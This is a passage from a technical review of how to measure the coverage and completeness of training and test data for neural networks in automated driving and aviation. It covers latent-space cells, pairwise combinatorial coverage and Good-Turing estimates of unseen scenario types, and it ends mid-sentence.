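| Lane keeping | 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| Lane keeping | 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11.7 million |
| Cruise control | 10,000 | 307, 70, 5 | 107,450 |

Every input began as a single interval. Most of the cuts for lane keeping came early, and Cheng and Yan observe that after 40,000 test cases most new ones agreed with those already tested. However, the last column gives the number of possible classes, which is the product of the interval counts, and 80,000 test cases can occupy at most 0.7% of them. Some of the agreement may therefore come from new cases that landed in empty classes, where there were no earlier cases to contradict them.

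The order of the search also affected the result. When the software processed the lane-keeping inputs in reverse order, the first 1,000 test cases produced 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3 intervals. The same data can therefore support very different classes, and there is no particular reason to treat either set as the true structure of the problem. The threshold search also cannot be applied directly to camera images, because the brightness of one pixel does not correspond to any condition on the road.

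### Classes learned from data

For richer data, researchers can derive the classes by clustering, which uses software to group data points by similarity without naming the groups. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of clustering to highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. It uses 9,841 scenarios to learn the classes and 4,217 to test them. Each scenario contains three seconds of positions and velocities for up to nine vehicles.

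The network learns a codebook of a fixed number of typical scenarios. An encoder compresses a scenario into 64 numbers, the software replaces these with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the traffic from that entry alone. Training improves the reconstruction. A small classifier also predicts whether the observed car will keep its lane, move left or move right, which makes scenarios with different outcomes more likely to go to different entries. The scenarios assigned to the same entry form a class.

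An earlier codebook of this type used only 49 of its 60 entries. Roßberg and colleagues pull neglected entries towards nearby data during training. Their codebooks with 64 and 128 entries used every entry, and their codebook with 256 entries used 253.

The software matches every scenario to its nearest codebook entry, even a scenario unlike any of the entries. Koopman describes a similar problem for a network trained on dry and wet roads. A damp road lies between the two groups of data, and the network may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A codebook with one dry entry and one wet entry would also assign the damp road to one of them, so nobody would see a gap.

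Byun and colleagues instead divide up a latent space, the compressed description that a network learns. They train a variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns an image into a short list of numbers and can produce a similar image from such a list. Their experiments use seven numbers, and they cut the range of each into five or six parts that contain equal shares of the training images. This gives 5⁷ = 78,125 or 6⁷ = 279,936 cells. Each cell is a candidate class, and coverage is the share of occupied cells.

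The team can turn an empty cell back into an image to see what is missing. In a demonstration with a simpler, two-dimensional space, Byun and colleagues left the digits 2 and 6 out of a small set of handwritten digits. Some of the empty cells produced images of a 2 or a 6.

They then evaluated the cells on nine networks, three for each of three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, recognising objects in small photographs, and predicting a steering angle from a dashboard camera. They went through a large pool of test images in random order and kept only those that increased coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. They repeated this with several criteria based on the network's neurons, and compared all the selections with random ones.

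On the steering task, 31% to 65% of the images selected with latent cells revealed a failure, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly selected images. The test recordings for this task differed considerably from the training recordings, which gives an advantage to criteria that select for novelty. On handwritten digits, latent cells did worse than random selection, at 7% to 8% against about 11%, but they kept the selection more balanced across the correct answers than the neuron criteria did. Picking the images about which the network was least certain generally helped find failures more than the choice of coverage criterion did.

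To evaluate the criteria for choosing training data, Byun and colleagues added 1,000 selected images to the training set, retrained each network and measured its performance on separate images. In steering, the largest improvement of latent cells over random selection was an average error of 0.049 compared with 0.057, while the neuron criteria reached between 0.045 and 0.049 on the same network. On average across the nine networks, latent cells were worse for retraining than the neuron criteria, and no criterion was consistently best.

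*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) also divides a latent space into parts of equal probability, but first filters out invalid images so that they cannot inflate coverage. In one experiment, Dola enlarged a test set with either a few images that had new features or many images that had none. The coverage measure reflected combinations of features and responded more strongly to their diversity than earlier measures did. The same division can be used to generate rare test images by sampling only from the thinly populated outer shell of the latent space.

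As *TEASMA* (2023) notes, the latent description is usable only for inputs from the same distribution as the autoencoder's training set. An autoencoder trained on daytime streets has no cells for night scenes. The detector also may not treat all images in a cell alike, because the cells group images by how they look. A pedestrian 60 metres away occupies few pixels, so seven numbers may describe the road and the sky but leave the pedestrian out.

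*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses the last hidden layer of the tested network instead of the separate generative model. The network's decision is based on this layer, so classes drawn there should follow its behaviour more closely. They would also repeat its errors. If the detector has learned to treat some wheelchair users as background, the classes would group them with background too.

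### Purer classes need more data

With all these methods, engineers must choose the number of classes. In a poster with the same title as their paper, Roßberg and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between purity and completeness. Scenarios within a finer class are more alike, but each class is rarer, so a dataset must be larger to include every class.

They measured purity by what the observed car did next. For each class, they calculated the entropy

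H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of keeping the lane, moving left or moving right. H is 0 if the outcome is certain and about 1.585 if all three are equally likely, so lower values mean purer classes.

For completeness, they assumed that one further, unobserved class exists. They then used a coupon-collector simulation to estimate how many scenarios a dataset needs for a 95% chance of containing every class, including the unobserved one. They repeated the simulation for three assumed frequencies of that class.

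| Classes | H, training scenarios | H, test scenarios | Scenarios needed, unseen class at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.042 | 0.56 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

At an assumed frequency of 1 in 1,000, the 9,841 training scenarios are more than enough for 64 classes, but 128 classes require almost 30,000. Whether the same recordings count as complete therefore depends on the size of the codebook. The higher requirement is about what one would expect if the rarest of the 128 classes contained a single training scenario.

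When the imagined class has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the number of classes makes no clear difference, because the imagined class is rarer than all the known ones and takes the longest to appear. Hauer and colleagues had earlier found that the number of classes had almost no effect in artificial datasets, with 2,991 scenarios needed for 15 classes and 3,001 for 45. Roßberg and colleagues attribute their different result to the many rare classes in their codebooks.

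The figures are approximate because the full calculation would have required trillions of simulations, and the researchers stopped at 100,000. They had also balanced the data to make lane changes as common as staying in lane, so the class frequencies do not match those of real motorway traffic.

The gain in purity is also smaller on new scenarios. With 253 classes, H is 0.004 on the scenarios used to train the codebook but 0.35 on new ones, so some of the apparent purity comes from overfitting. Using more classes did not improve predictions of the car's next move, and Roßberg and colleagues conclude that they still lack a metric for choosing the best number of classes.

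This gives teams an incentive to merge classes, because merging can make a dataset look more complete. In the night example, "pedestrian at night" is easy to fill, while collecting 300 test encounters with dark clothing on wet roads would take about 15,000 random night encounters. A team can limit how much data it has to collect by splitting a class only where the required response or the detector's miss rate differs. Separating every type of clothing from every type of road surface would create many more classes to fill, most of which would have the same miss rate as their neighbours.

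## Coverage of combinations of conditions

When a team describes scenes by many conditions at once, it soon has more classes than it can fill with data. It can instead require the data to include every combination of a few conditions at a time, such as every pair.

### From full coverage to pairs

The method starts with categorisations like those of Cheng and Yan. For the pedestrian detector, one might describe the weather as sunny, cloudy or rainy, and another the lighting as day, dusk or night. Each combination of values is a class. With 20 categorisations of 3 values each, the number of classes is

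3^20 = 3,486,784,401.

A team that collected one new class every second would need about 110 years to collect them all.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes k-projection coverage. To apply it, a team chooses a small number k and looks at every set of k categorisations separately, ignoring the others. With k = 2, an image of a child on a rainy night counts towards "rain, night", "rain, child" and "night, child".

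Twenty conditions with three possible values each form 190 pairs. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, so there are 1,710 in total. The conditions also form 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each, so there are 30,780 in total. The paper gives 10,260 for the triples, which is 1,140 × 9 and does not follow from its formula.

| k | Combinations to cover | Fewest images that could suffice |
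|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,710 | 9 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 27 |
| 4 | 392,445 | 81 |
| 6 | 28,256,040 | 729 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 3,486,784,401 |

The last column gives only a lower limit on the number of images. Each image contains one combination from each set of k conditions, so coverage always requires at least 3^k images, and usually more.

The saving comes at a price, which a smaller example shows. Suppose there are three conditions with two values each, and the training set consists of four images:

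| Image | Lighting | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child |
| 3 | Dusk | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Dusk | Rain | Adult |

These images cover all 12 pairs, including "dusk, rain", "dusk, child" and "rain, child", but none of them shows a child in the rain at dusk. A team that needs this combination must set k to 3 or list it as an explicit requirement.

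### Weights and constraints

One image per combination is rarely enough for training. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka let engineers assign a weight to each value, and the weights determine how many data points a combination needs. If night has a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 2, the pair "night, rain" needs 3 × 2 = 6. Engineers may also add the weights or take the larger one. Coverage is then

cov_k = Σ min(N(v), W(v)) / Σ W(v),

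where both sums run over all permitted combinations v of k values, N(v) is the number of data points that contain v, and W(v) is the number required. Because of the minimum, a thousand surplus images of sunny days can't make up for a missing image of a rainy night.

Each weight applies to a single value, so a team cannot raise the requirement for one dangerous pair without also raising it for other pairs. For example, a higher weight for night increases the required number of dry nights as well as rainy ones.

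Constraints exclude combinations that cannot occur, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. Cheng and colleagues included this constraint in a demonstration with a simulator. The weather had three possible values, and each of five other conditions, such as whether there was oncoming traffic, had two. That gives 70 pairs of values, of which 69 are possible. Their software started from five images and proposed six more, which the simulator rendered. The 11 images covered all 69 pairs but at most 15% of the possible combinations of all six conditions.

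Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) give an example in *nn-dependability-kit* using photographs of a German motorway. They categorise the photographs by weather, day or night, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 classes and 57 pairs of conditions from different categorisations. Six photographs cover 6 of the 72 classes (8.3%) but 32 of the 57 pairs (56%). The software suggests adding an image of a cloudy night in the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend, which would cover seven more pairs.

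All six photographs show the same location, so the road's curvature presumably never changes. That alone would account for 18 of the 25 missing pairs. A viewer might well notice the varied weather and light but overlook that the road is always the same shape.

### What becomes easier and what stays hard

For a fixed k, the number of data points needed for full coverage is at most polynomial in the number of conditions, whereas covering every class requires exponentially many. Cheng and colleagues give the upper limit

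C(n, k) · m^k · β^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n conditions, m is the number of values per condition, and β is the largest weight.

Measuring k-projection coverage is also easier. Calculating the exact share of all classes that a dataset covers requires counting the classes that the constraints permit. This is equivalent to counting the solutions of a logical formula, a #P-hard problem for which no known method is fast in general. With k-projection coverage, software checks whether the constraints permit each combination in a much shorter list. A single check can still be difficult if the constraints are complicated. Without constraints, no checks are necessary and the calculation takes polynomial time.

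Finding the smallest set of additional images is easy when k is 1. Each new image can supply one missing value for every condition, so the number of images needed equals the largest number of values missing from any one condition. For triples, even deciding whether one new image can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Cheng and colleagues prove this by translating a classic logic puzzle into images. In the translated problem, each existing image makes one triple of values useless for raising coverage, and the new image must avoid all of these triples.

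These worst-case results need not prevent a team from finding useful test cases in practice. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka formulate the search for the best next image as an integer programming problem, which commercial software can solve. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch used PICT, an open-source software-testing tool, which took under ten seconds to propose the missing test cases for a dataset with 38 conditions and more than 10,000 images. The set may not be the smallest possible, but a few unnecessary images add little to a collection of that size.

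Collecting the images is harder than choosing them. If each of the 1,710 pairs must appear in 500 encounters, the dataset needs at least 4,500 encounters, because each encounter covers 190 pairs. That minimum is only possible if the encounters are selected to cover all pairs equally. Random driving takes far more when a pair is rare. If two conditions are independent and each holds in 1% of encounters, both hold in 1 of 10,000, so the team would need about 5 million random encounters to find 500 with both conditions.

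### How many conditions a failure needs

Software testers call this approach combinatorial testing, and its usual form is pairwise testing. It assumes that most failures need only a few interacting conditions. As evidence for ordinary software, Gladisch and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo and report that many errors in spacecraft and medical software resulted from a single condition or from two together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has continued to develop the method.

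The premise that failures depend on only a few conditions is plausible for software because programmers write conditions explicitly. A faulty line that runs only if the speed is above 50 and the brake is off can cause a failure only when both are true, and few lines combine six such tests. A neural network has no such lines, and it may fail because many conditions each make its task slightly harder.

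Suppose a pedestrian detector finds a person whenever a visibility score is above zero. An easy scene scores 10, and night, rain, dark clothing and partial concealment each subtract 3. With any three of these conditions, the score is 1 and the detector still finds the person. With all four, the score is −2 and it misses them. A dataset could cover every combination of three conditions without including a scene that has all four. These figures are invented, but a neural network could behave this way.

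Evidence from automated driving is limited. In the conference poster *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues give two examples from accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which they count as two factors. In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle in rain and the direction of the sun, which they count as three.

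Both examples show that combinations matter, but two accidents are too few to estimate what share of failures involve two or three conditions. The number of conditions also depends on how an investigator describes the accident. Adding the truck's position across the road would bring the first case to three. Gladisch and colleagues apply the premise to image data but do not test it on a network.

### Training data and accuracy

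NIST and Virginia Tech researchers connected combination coverage of training data to a network's accuracy in one experiment with satellite images. The abstract of *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes the task as deciding whether an image contained an aircraft. The researchers trained one model on a set of 21,151 images and another on a set of 10,849, then applied each model to the other set.

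The model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one. The model trained on the smaller set showed no drop on the larger one, although one would normally expect more training data to help. The researchers explain the result with a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares the combinations in the two sets. If S is the set of combinations in the training data and T the set in the data where the model will work, the basic quantity is

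share of new combinations = |T \ S| / |T|,

where T \ S contains the combinations that occur in T but not in S.

The share of condition pairs in the test data that are missing from the training data can differ greatly depending on which of the two datasets is used for training. In an invented example, the larger dataset contains 150 pairs and the smaller one contains the same 150 plus 50 others. A model trained on the larger dataset and tested on the smaller one encounters 50 new pairs out of 200, or 25%, while a model trained on the smaller one and tested on the larger encounters none. A smaller dataset can therefore prepare a model better than a larger one.

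The abstract gives no accuracy figures and uses the measure to explain a result that was already known. According to the abstract, the measure could have predicted that result. But with only two directions to compare, a measure unrelated to accuracy would have an even chance of picking the worse one. The two sets may also have differed in ways that the labelled conditions did not record.

The closest other evidence is a retraining experiment by Byun and colleagues, who selected training images by combinations of a generative model's latent values rather than by labelled conditions. No coverage criterion was consistently best in their experiment. A more direct test would train the same detector on several datasets of equal size that contain each condition equally often but cover different numbers of pairs of conditions. If the detectors trained with higher pair coverage missed fewer people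 in new combinations, the result would support the criterion in a way the aircraft example cannot.

### Coverage of existing datasets

More studies measure the coverage of existing data than test its effect. Gladisch and colleagues examine two public sets of street images, Cityscapes and Audi's AEV. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) classifies simulated city driving. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to aircraft.

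| Study | Data measured | Combinations counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladisch and colleagues | 2,307 Cityscapes training images | 2,244 pairs | 89.8% |
| Gladisch and colleagues | 464 Cityscapes validation images | 2,244 pairs | 82.9% |
| Gladisch and colleagues | 10,557 AEV training and validation images | 2,812 pairs | 96.4% |
| Schallau and colleagues | 113,767 segments of simulated driving | All classes in a tree of features | 26% |
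| De Gelder and colleagues | Over 200,000 scenarios from recorded traffic | 180 pairs, 10 examples each | 100% |
| Stefani and colleagues | 1.97 million states from simulated flights | 76,416 full combinations | 2.62% |

The percentages are not comparable because each study counts different things. Only the image datasets include training data.

The Cityscapes street images lack detailed labels for conditions such as weather, so Gladisch and colleagues used the dataset's object labels. Each of 34 labels, such as "person" or "bus", counted as present if it occupied at least 50 pixels. PICT calculated that 13 suitable images could cover all 2,244 pairs of label values, yet the 2,307 training images missed about 229. Three labels, including "licence plate", had the same value in every image. This accounts for 195 of the missing pairs, so most of the gap comes from those labels rather than from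 a lack of variety in the streets. The validation images included no tunnels, so they could not be used to test how well a network handles tunnels.

In a separate experiment, the Bosch team drew random test cases from a model with 10 conditions and 321 possible pairs. PICT needed 21 cases to cover every pair. Twenty-one random cases missed 28.5 pairs on average, 50 missed about 3, and 100 usually missed none. The random sampling was meant to imitate untargeted driving, but the cases came from the model, not from traffic. Real driving would probably miss more pairs, because some conditions are much rarer than others.

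For simulated driving, Schallau and colleagues arranged features in a tree, so that "overtaking", for example, can occur only under "multi-lane road". This removes many impossible combinations without separate constraints. Software decides from the recording whether each feature applies. For instance, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is on a junction for at least 80% of the segment.

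The recordings covered every class of road layout and traffic signs after 12,233 segments. Coverage was 48% when the researchers combined the layout with the behaviour of other road users, and 26% for the full tree, which left 3,702 classes unseen. In the 48% analysis, 15 classes contained 85,120 of the 113,767 segments. The 1,104 hours of data are not all independent, because the researchers produced them by analysing 100 five-minute simulations from the viewpoint of every vehicle in each one.

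A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful to a reader, so Schallau and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, such as overtaking combined with a red light, or a stop sign combined with heavy traffic. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the multi-lane segments, which explains many of the gaps. The pairwise analysis was useful here for diagnosing gaps, even though the researchers' goal was to cover full classes.

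**Motorway recordings.** De Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, sorted scenarios into 10 categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle", and attached up to 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, their measure is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n · number of tags · number of categories).

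This measure has the same form as k-projection coverage with equal weights, but it counts only pairs of one tag and one category, not pairs of tags. Every such pair occurred at least 12 times, so coverage was complete for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from the published counts is about 97%. Almost all of the shortfall is in two categories in which the observed car changes lane near other vehicles. A team could use that result to plan further recordings, though the researchers leave the right value of n to other methods.

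Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, studied VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The European aviation regulator asks for coverage of the whole operational design domain, so they counted combinations of all five variables rather than pairs. They divided the variables' ranges into intervals, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then fixed two variables, the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical rate, at one value each, which left 192,000.

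Physical constraints removed another 60%. One of them sets a maximum difference in altitude for each time τ before the aircraft are closest. In feet and seconds, this is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ).

Aircraft that are 1,000 feet apart ten seconds before their closest approach can close at most 533 feet in that time, so they cannot come within 100 feet of each other and the combination is unnecessary. Removing unnecessary combinations lowered coverage from 3.36% to 2.62% because they included more than two thirds of the combinations in the data. The lower figure is more relevant because it leaves out encounters that pose no danger.

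The constraints follow from physics, but the much larger reduction made before applying them depended on a decision about what to analyse. The other aircraft flew level in the simulated scenarios, so a dataset covering all 76,416 combinations would still contain no encounter in which it climbs.

This example also shows why covering pairs of values can be insufficient. Two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically and closing at 50 feet per second will be at the same altitude in 10 seconds. Whether that is dangerous depends on the combination of altitude, vertical rate and time. A dataset could cover every pair of values for these variables and still include few encounters in which the aircraft nearly collide.

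### The cost and accuracy of labels

Engineers can count combinations only after someone has labelled the data. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to make labelling cheaper, using 90,000 real driving scenes from the fleet of Nuro, an automated driving company. The labels recorded which of 68 types of traffic conflict each scene contained. A largely automated annotator labelled 10,000 scenes, and the researchers used most of these to train a large vision-language model, which labelled the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce the larger model's labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed.

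| Labeller | Time per scene | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10–15 minutes | Not measured |
| Vision-language model | 69.4 seconds | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 0.80 |

Labelling all 90,000 scenes would take people about 18,750 hours and SCOUT about 180. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the system finds. The reference labels for the test came mostly from the automated annotator, so the scores do not show how closely SCOUT agrees with careful human judgement. The vision-language model's complete set of labels matched the reference labels in 76.2% of scenes, but Yildiz and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure for SCOUT.

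Label errors matter more for coverage than for most statistics, because a few wrong labels can make a combination with no examples appear covered. Suppose no scene in a collection of 90,000 shows a wheelchair user at night, but the labeling software wrongly reports this pair in 0.1% of scenes. The team would count 90 examples and conclude that it had enough. People can prevent this with little effort by checking the scenes labeled with the rarest combinations, but missed labels are harder to find because they could be in any scene.

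### Coverage depends on the chosen conditions

Combination coverage applies only to the conditions that someone chose to label, even if every label is correct. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) propose pair coverage as a measure of whether training data include all important scenarios. They state the assumption that the data have labels for the specified operating conditions.

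In the earlier night example, the detector missed 75.5% of people in dark clothing on wet roads. If the team has categorisations for lighting, weather and age but none for clothing or road surface, its training set can reach 100% coverage for every k and still contain almost no such people. Increasing k does not help, because it only checks larger combinations of the same conditions.

The same problem arises when the labels are too general. De Gelder and colleagues found that their 10 categories described only about 75% of the moments in the motorway data. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%. They note that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also achieve 100% but capture almost nothing important.

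Labels for a whole image can also omit how the objects in it relate. An image that contains a person and a bus counts as covering that pair whether the person is stepping out in front of the bus or standing on the opposite pavement. Koopman's two stop-sign scenes would have the same object labels although they require different responses. Engineers can add a categorisation for the relation, but they first have to recognise that it matters.

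Gladisch and colleagues tested what happens when a team adds a condition late. Their model of roads and lanes had 15 conditions, and 420 test cases covered all pairs of condition values. They then added road friction, with four values. If all existing cases had normal friction, the team needed 63 more. If friction had varied at random without being labelled, the existing cases usually covered all the new pairs. Likewise, training images collected under varied conditions may already include the right examples when a new condition is added, but someone still has to label them.

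Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no labels for conditions. It treats each neuron in a layer as a condition with two values, on and off, and counts the pairs or triples of values that the data produce. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible patterns but only 130,560 possible pairs of values. The measure could detect a difference that no engineer has named, such as reflections on a wet road. Like other neuron coverage measures, though, it misses any difference that the network does not respond to.

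## Estimating how much has not been seen

Combination coverage can reveal gaps only among conditions that a team has chosen to label. But the number of scenario types that appear only once in a team's recorded driving is a clue to how many types have not appeared yet. Suppose two teams have each recorded 10,000 scenarios and found 100 types. Every type occurs at least 50 times in the first team's data, while 60 of the types occur only once in the second team's. The second team should expect more new types in its next recordings than the first.

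*Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) describes missing classes of scenario as an "unseen species problem", like that of biologists estimating how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. The paper treats variety within a class, such as whether the data contain braking at enough different speeds, as a separate problem.

### The coupon-collector criterion

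The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many random draws it takes to complete a set. Someone who buys football stickers at random, for example, will fill most of an album quickly and then wait a long time for the last few. Hauer and colleagues apply the problem to recorded driving to decide when a list of scenario types is complete enough to base tests on, but they do not examine training data.

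A team using their method sorts its R recorded scenarios into types and calculates the share pⱼ of each. It then adds one hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with an assumed probability p_new, and scales down the others so that the total is still 1:

pⱼ′ = (1 − p_new) · pⱼ.

A simulation draws scenarios at random from these types until it has drawn every type, including the hypothetical one, and records the number of draws. The team repeats the simulation many times and finds the number of draws, S, within which a chosen share τ of the simulations drew every type. If R is greater than S and no new type has appeared, the team can stop recording.

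Hauer and colleagues tried this on four distributions. One has six types of city scenario and is based on American driving data. They invented the other three. The table shows S for τ = 99%. The last row is a separate calculation of the number of draws needed to find the hypothetical type alone.

| Distribution | Known types | Rarest known type | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
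|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, invented | 15 | 0.025 | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| Motorway, invented | 45 | 0.003 | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| City, from real data | 6 | 0.0019 | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, invented | 30 | 0.0001 | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |
| Hypothetical type alone | – | – | 4,603 | 46,050 | 460,515 |

The central example is the motorway distribution with 45 types, for which 50,000 recorded scenarios are assumed. That is more than the 46,561 needed for a p_new of 0.0001, so a team interested only in types at least that common could stop recording. For a p_new of 0.00001, it would have to continue to 512,982 scenarios.

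The calculation for test kilometres without a collision also reproduces most of this table. The chance that n independent draws miss a type of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p.

The simulation is more informative than the formula only when known types are about as rare as the hypothetical one. The invented city distribution has 15 types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and most of the wait is for these types at the two larger values of p_new. The two motorway figures for a p_new of 0.00001 are about 11% higher than the formula gives. The known motorway types are far too common to account for this difference, and the paper does not explain it.

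The result therefore depends almost entirely on p_new, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult to choose in advance. Suppose a car encounters a new scenario every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. The 46,561 scenarios then correspond to about 388 hours of driving. A scenario type with a probability of 0.00001 occurs on average once in 833 hours, so a large fleet would still encounter it often.

### What the 99% means

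Hauer and colleagues conclude from their central example that "with a probability of 99% there exists no new scenario" whose probability is 0.0001 or higher. The calculation does not support this conclusion, which is about how likely such a scenario type is to exist given that the data do not contain it. The calculation gives the probability that the data would contain the type if it existed.

To get from one to the other, a team needs to judge how likely such a type was before it looked at the data. A type with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 0.67% chance of being absent from 50,000 scenarios. If π is the team's initial probability that the type exists, Bayes' rule gives the probability after the search as

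0.0067π / (0.0067π + 1 − π).

The result is 0.7% if π is 50%, 5.7% if π is 90%, and 40% if π is 99%. The first figure is close to what Hauer and colleagues claim. High values of π are reasonable for a city street, where experienced engineers expect their own lists to be incomplete. Without choosing π, the team can claim that its procedure had at least a 99% chance of finding any particular type this common.

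The guarantee also applies to only one hypothetical type at a time. If 100 unknown types each have a probability of 0.0001, a team that records 46,050 scenarios will miss one on average, and the chance of missing at least one is about 63%. The team would need about 92,000 scenarios for a 99% chance of finding them all.

The team can get a stronger result from the same amount of data by completing its list of scenario types before it records the scenarios used to test the list. Suppose it then records n scenarios and all of them fit the list. If M is the total probability of everything missing from the list, the chance of this outcome is (1 − M)ⁿ. After 46,050 such scenarios, the team can claim with 99% confidence that M is below 0.0001, however many types are missing. The recordings used to make the list do not count towards the 46,050, because any type in them would have been added to the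 list.

### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

The total probability M is the missing mass, which is the share of future scenarios that will belong to types absent from the data. A team often has no separate recordings with which to bound it, but it can estimate it from the same data that produced the list. The standard method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

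M ≈ F₁ / n,

where F₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once and n is the number of recorded scenarios.

This works because each recorded scenario can be treated as the next one for a team that has only the other n − 1. It would surprise that team if its type did not appear in their data, which happens exactly when the type occurs once in the full data. F₁/n is therefore the share of recorded scenarios that would have been surprises, and the next scenario should be a surprise about as often.

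In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass is

E[M] = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

and the expected value of the estimate is

E[F₁ / n] = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is almost 1 for a rare type, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. It requires no assumption about how many types exist.

Suppose that, besides some common types, there are 1,000 rare ones with a probability of 0.00001 each, which together make up 1% of traffic. A team records 50,000 scenarios. The expected number of occurrences of each rare type is 0.5, so the numbers come out as follows:

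| Occurrences in the data | Expected number of rare types | Their share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 607 | 0.61% |
| One | 303 | 0.30% |
| Two or more | 90 | 0.09% |

The true missing mass is about 607 × 0.00001, or 0.61%. The team does not know that figure, but it can estimate it by counting the 303 types that occur once and calculating 303 / 50,000, which is also 0.61%. The estimate would usually be within about 0.09 percentage points of the true value.

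In this example, a single-type calculation would be accurate but misleading. The 50,000 scenarios are enough to find almost any type with a probability of 0.0001, and every unseen type is rarer than that, but the combined probability of the unseen types is about 60 times that figure. Under Hauer and colleagues' full simulation, the team could not stop here, because the criterion also requires enough scenarios to find the known types. Since 303 of these have an estimated probability of 1 in 50,000 each, the team would need about 516,000 scenarios. The criterion would therefore fail because so many types occurred only once, but it would not measure how much of traffic is missing.

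The team can also check the Good-Turing estimate against new scenarios. At a missing mass of 0.61%, about 6 of the next 1,000 should be of a type not yet seen. If 25 are, something is wrong with the estimate or the traffic has changed.

For training data, a type with one example is hardly better than a type with none. The same method can estimate the share of traffic that belongs to types with exactly r examples:

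share ≈ (r + 1) · Fᵣ₊₁ / n,

where Fᵣ₊₁ is the number of types that occur r + 1 times. About 76 rare types should occur twice in the example, so the estimated share of types with one example is 2 × 76 / 50,000, or 0.30%. Together with the missing mass, this means that about 0.9% of traffic belongs to types for which the team has at most one example.

The calculation has to use recordings that reflect real traffic. Searching for rare scenarios or staging them changes how often each type occurs in the training set, so counting the types that appear there only once would not estimate what is missing on the road. The team can instead estimate the missing mass from ordinary drives, then check whether the training set has enough examples of each type found in those drives.

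A missing mass of 0.61% does not mean a 0.61% chance of an accident, because many unseen types may be harmless, while a single one could be extremely dangerous. Deriving a limit on risk from the missing mass requires further assumptions. The estimate also doesn't show how quickly more recording will reduce the missing mass. Progress is slow if the missing mass consists of very many extremely rare types, as in Koopman's heavy-tail testing ceiling.

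### Completeness for continuous parameters

Counting types does not show whether the data contain enough variety within each type. For example, the data may contain thousands of examples of braking, all of them gentle. De Gelder and colleagues address this for single activities, which they treat as the building blocks of scenarios. They describe each recorded activity by d numbers and ask how closely the distribution in the data matches the distribution in real traffic.

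They estimate the distribution by placing a small bell curve on each recorded event and averaging the curves, a technique known as kernel density estimation. The width of the curves, or bandwidth, is h. If f is the true density and f̂ the estimate from n events, the error they want to measure is

MISE(n) = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx ],

the mean integrated squared error. A low value means that the data represent the activity well.

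Nobody knows f, so de Gelder and colleagues use a standard approximation and substitute f̂ for f in it:

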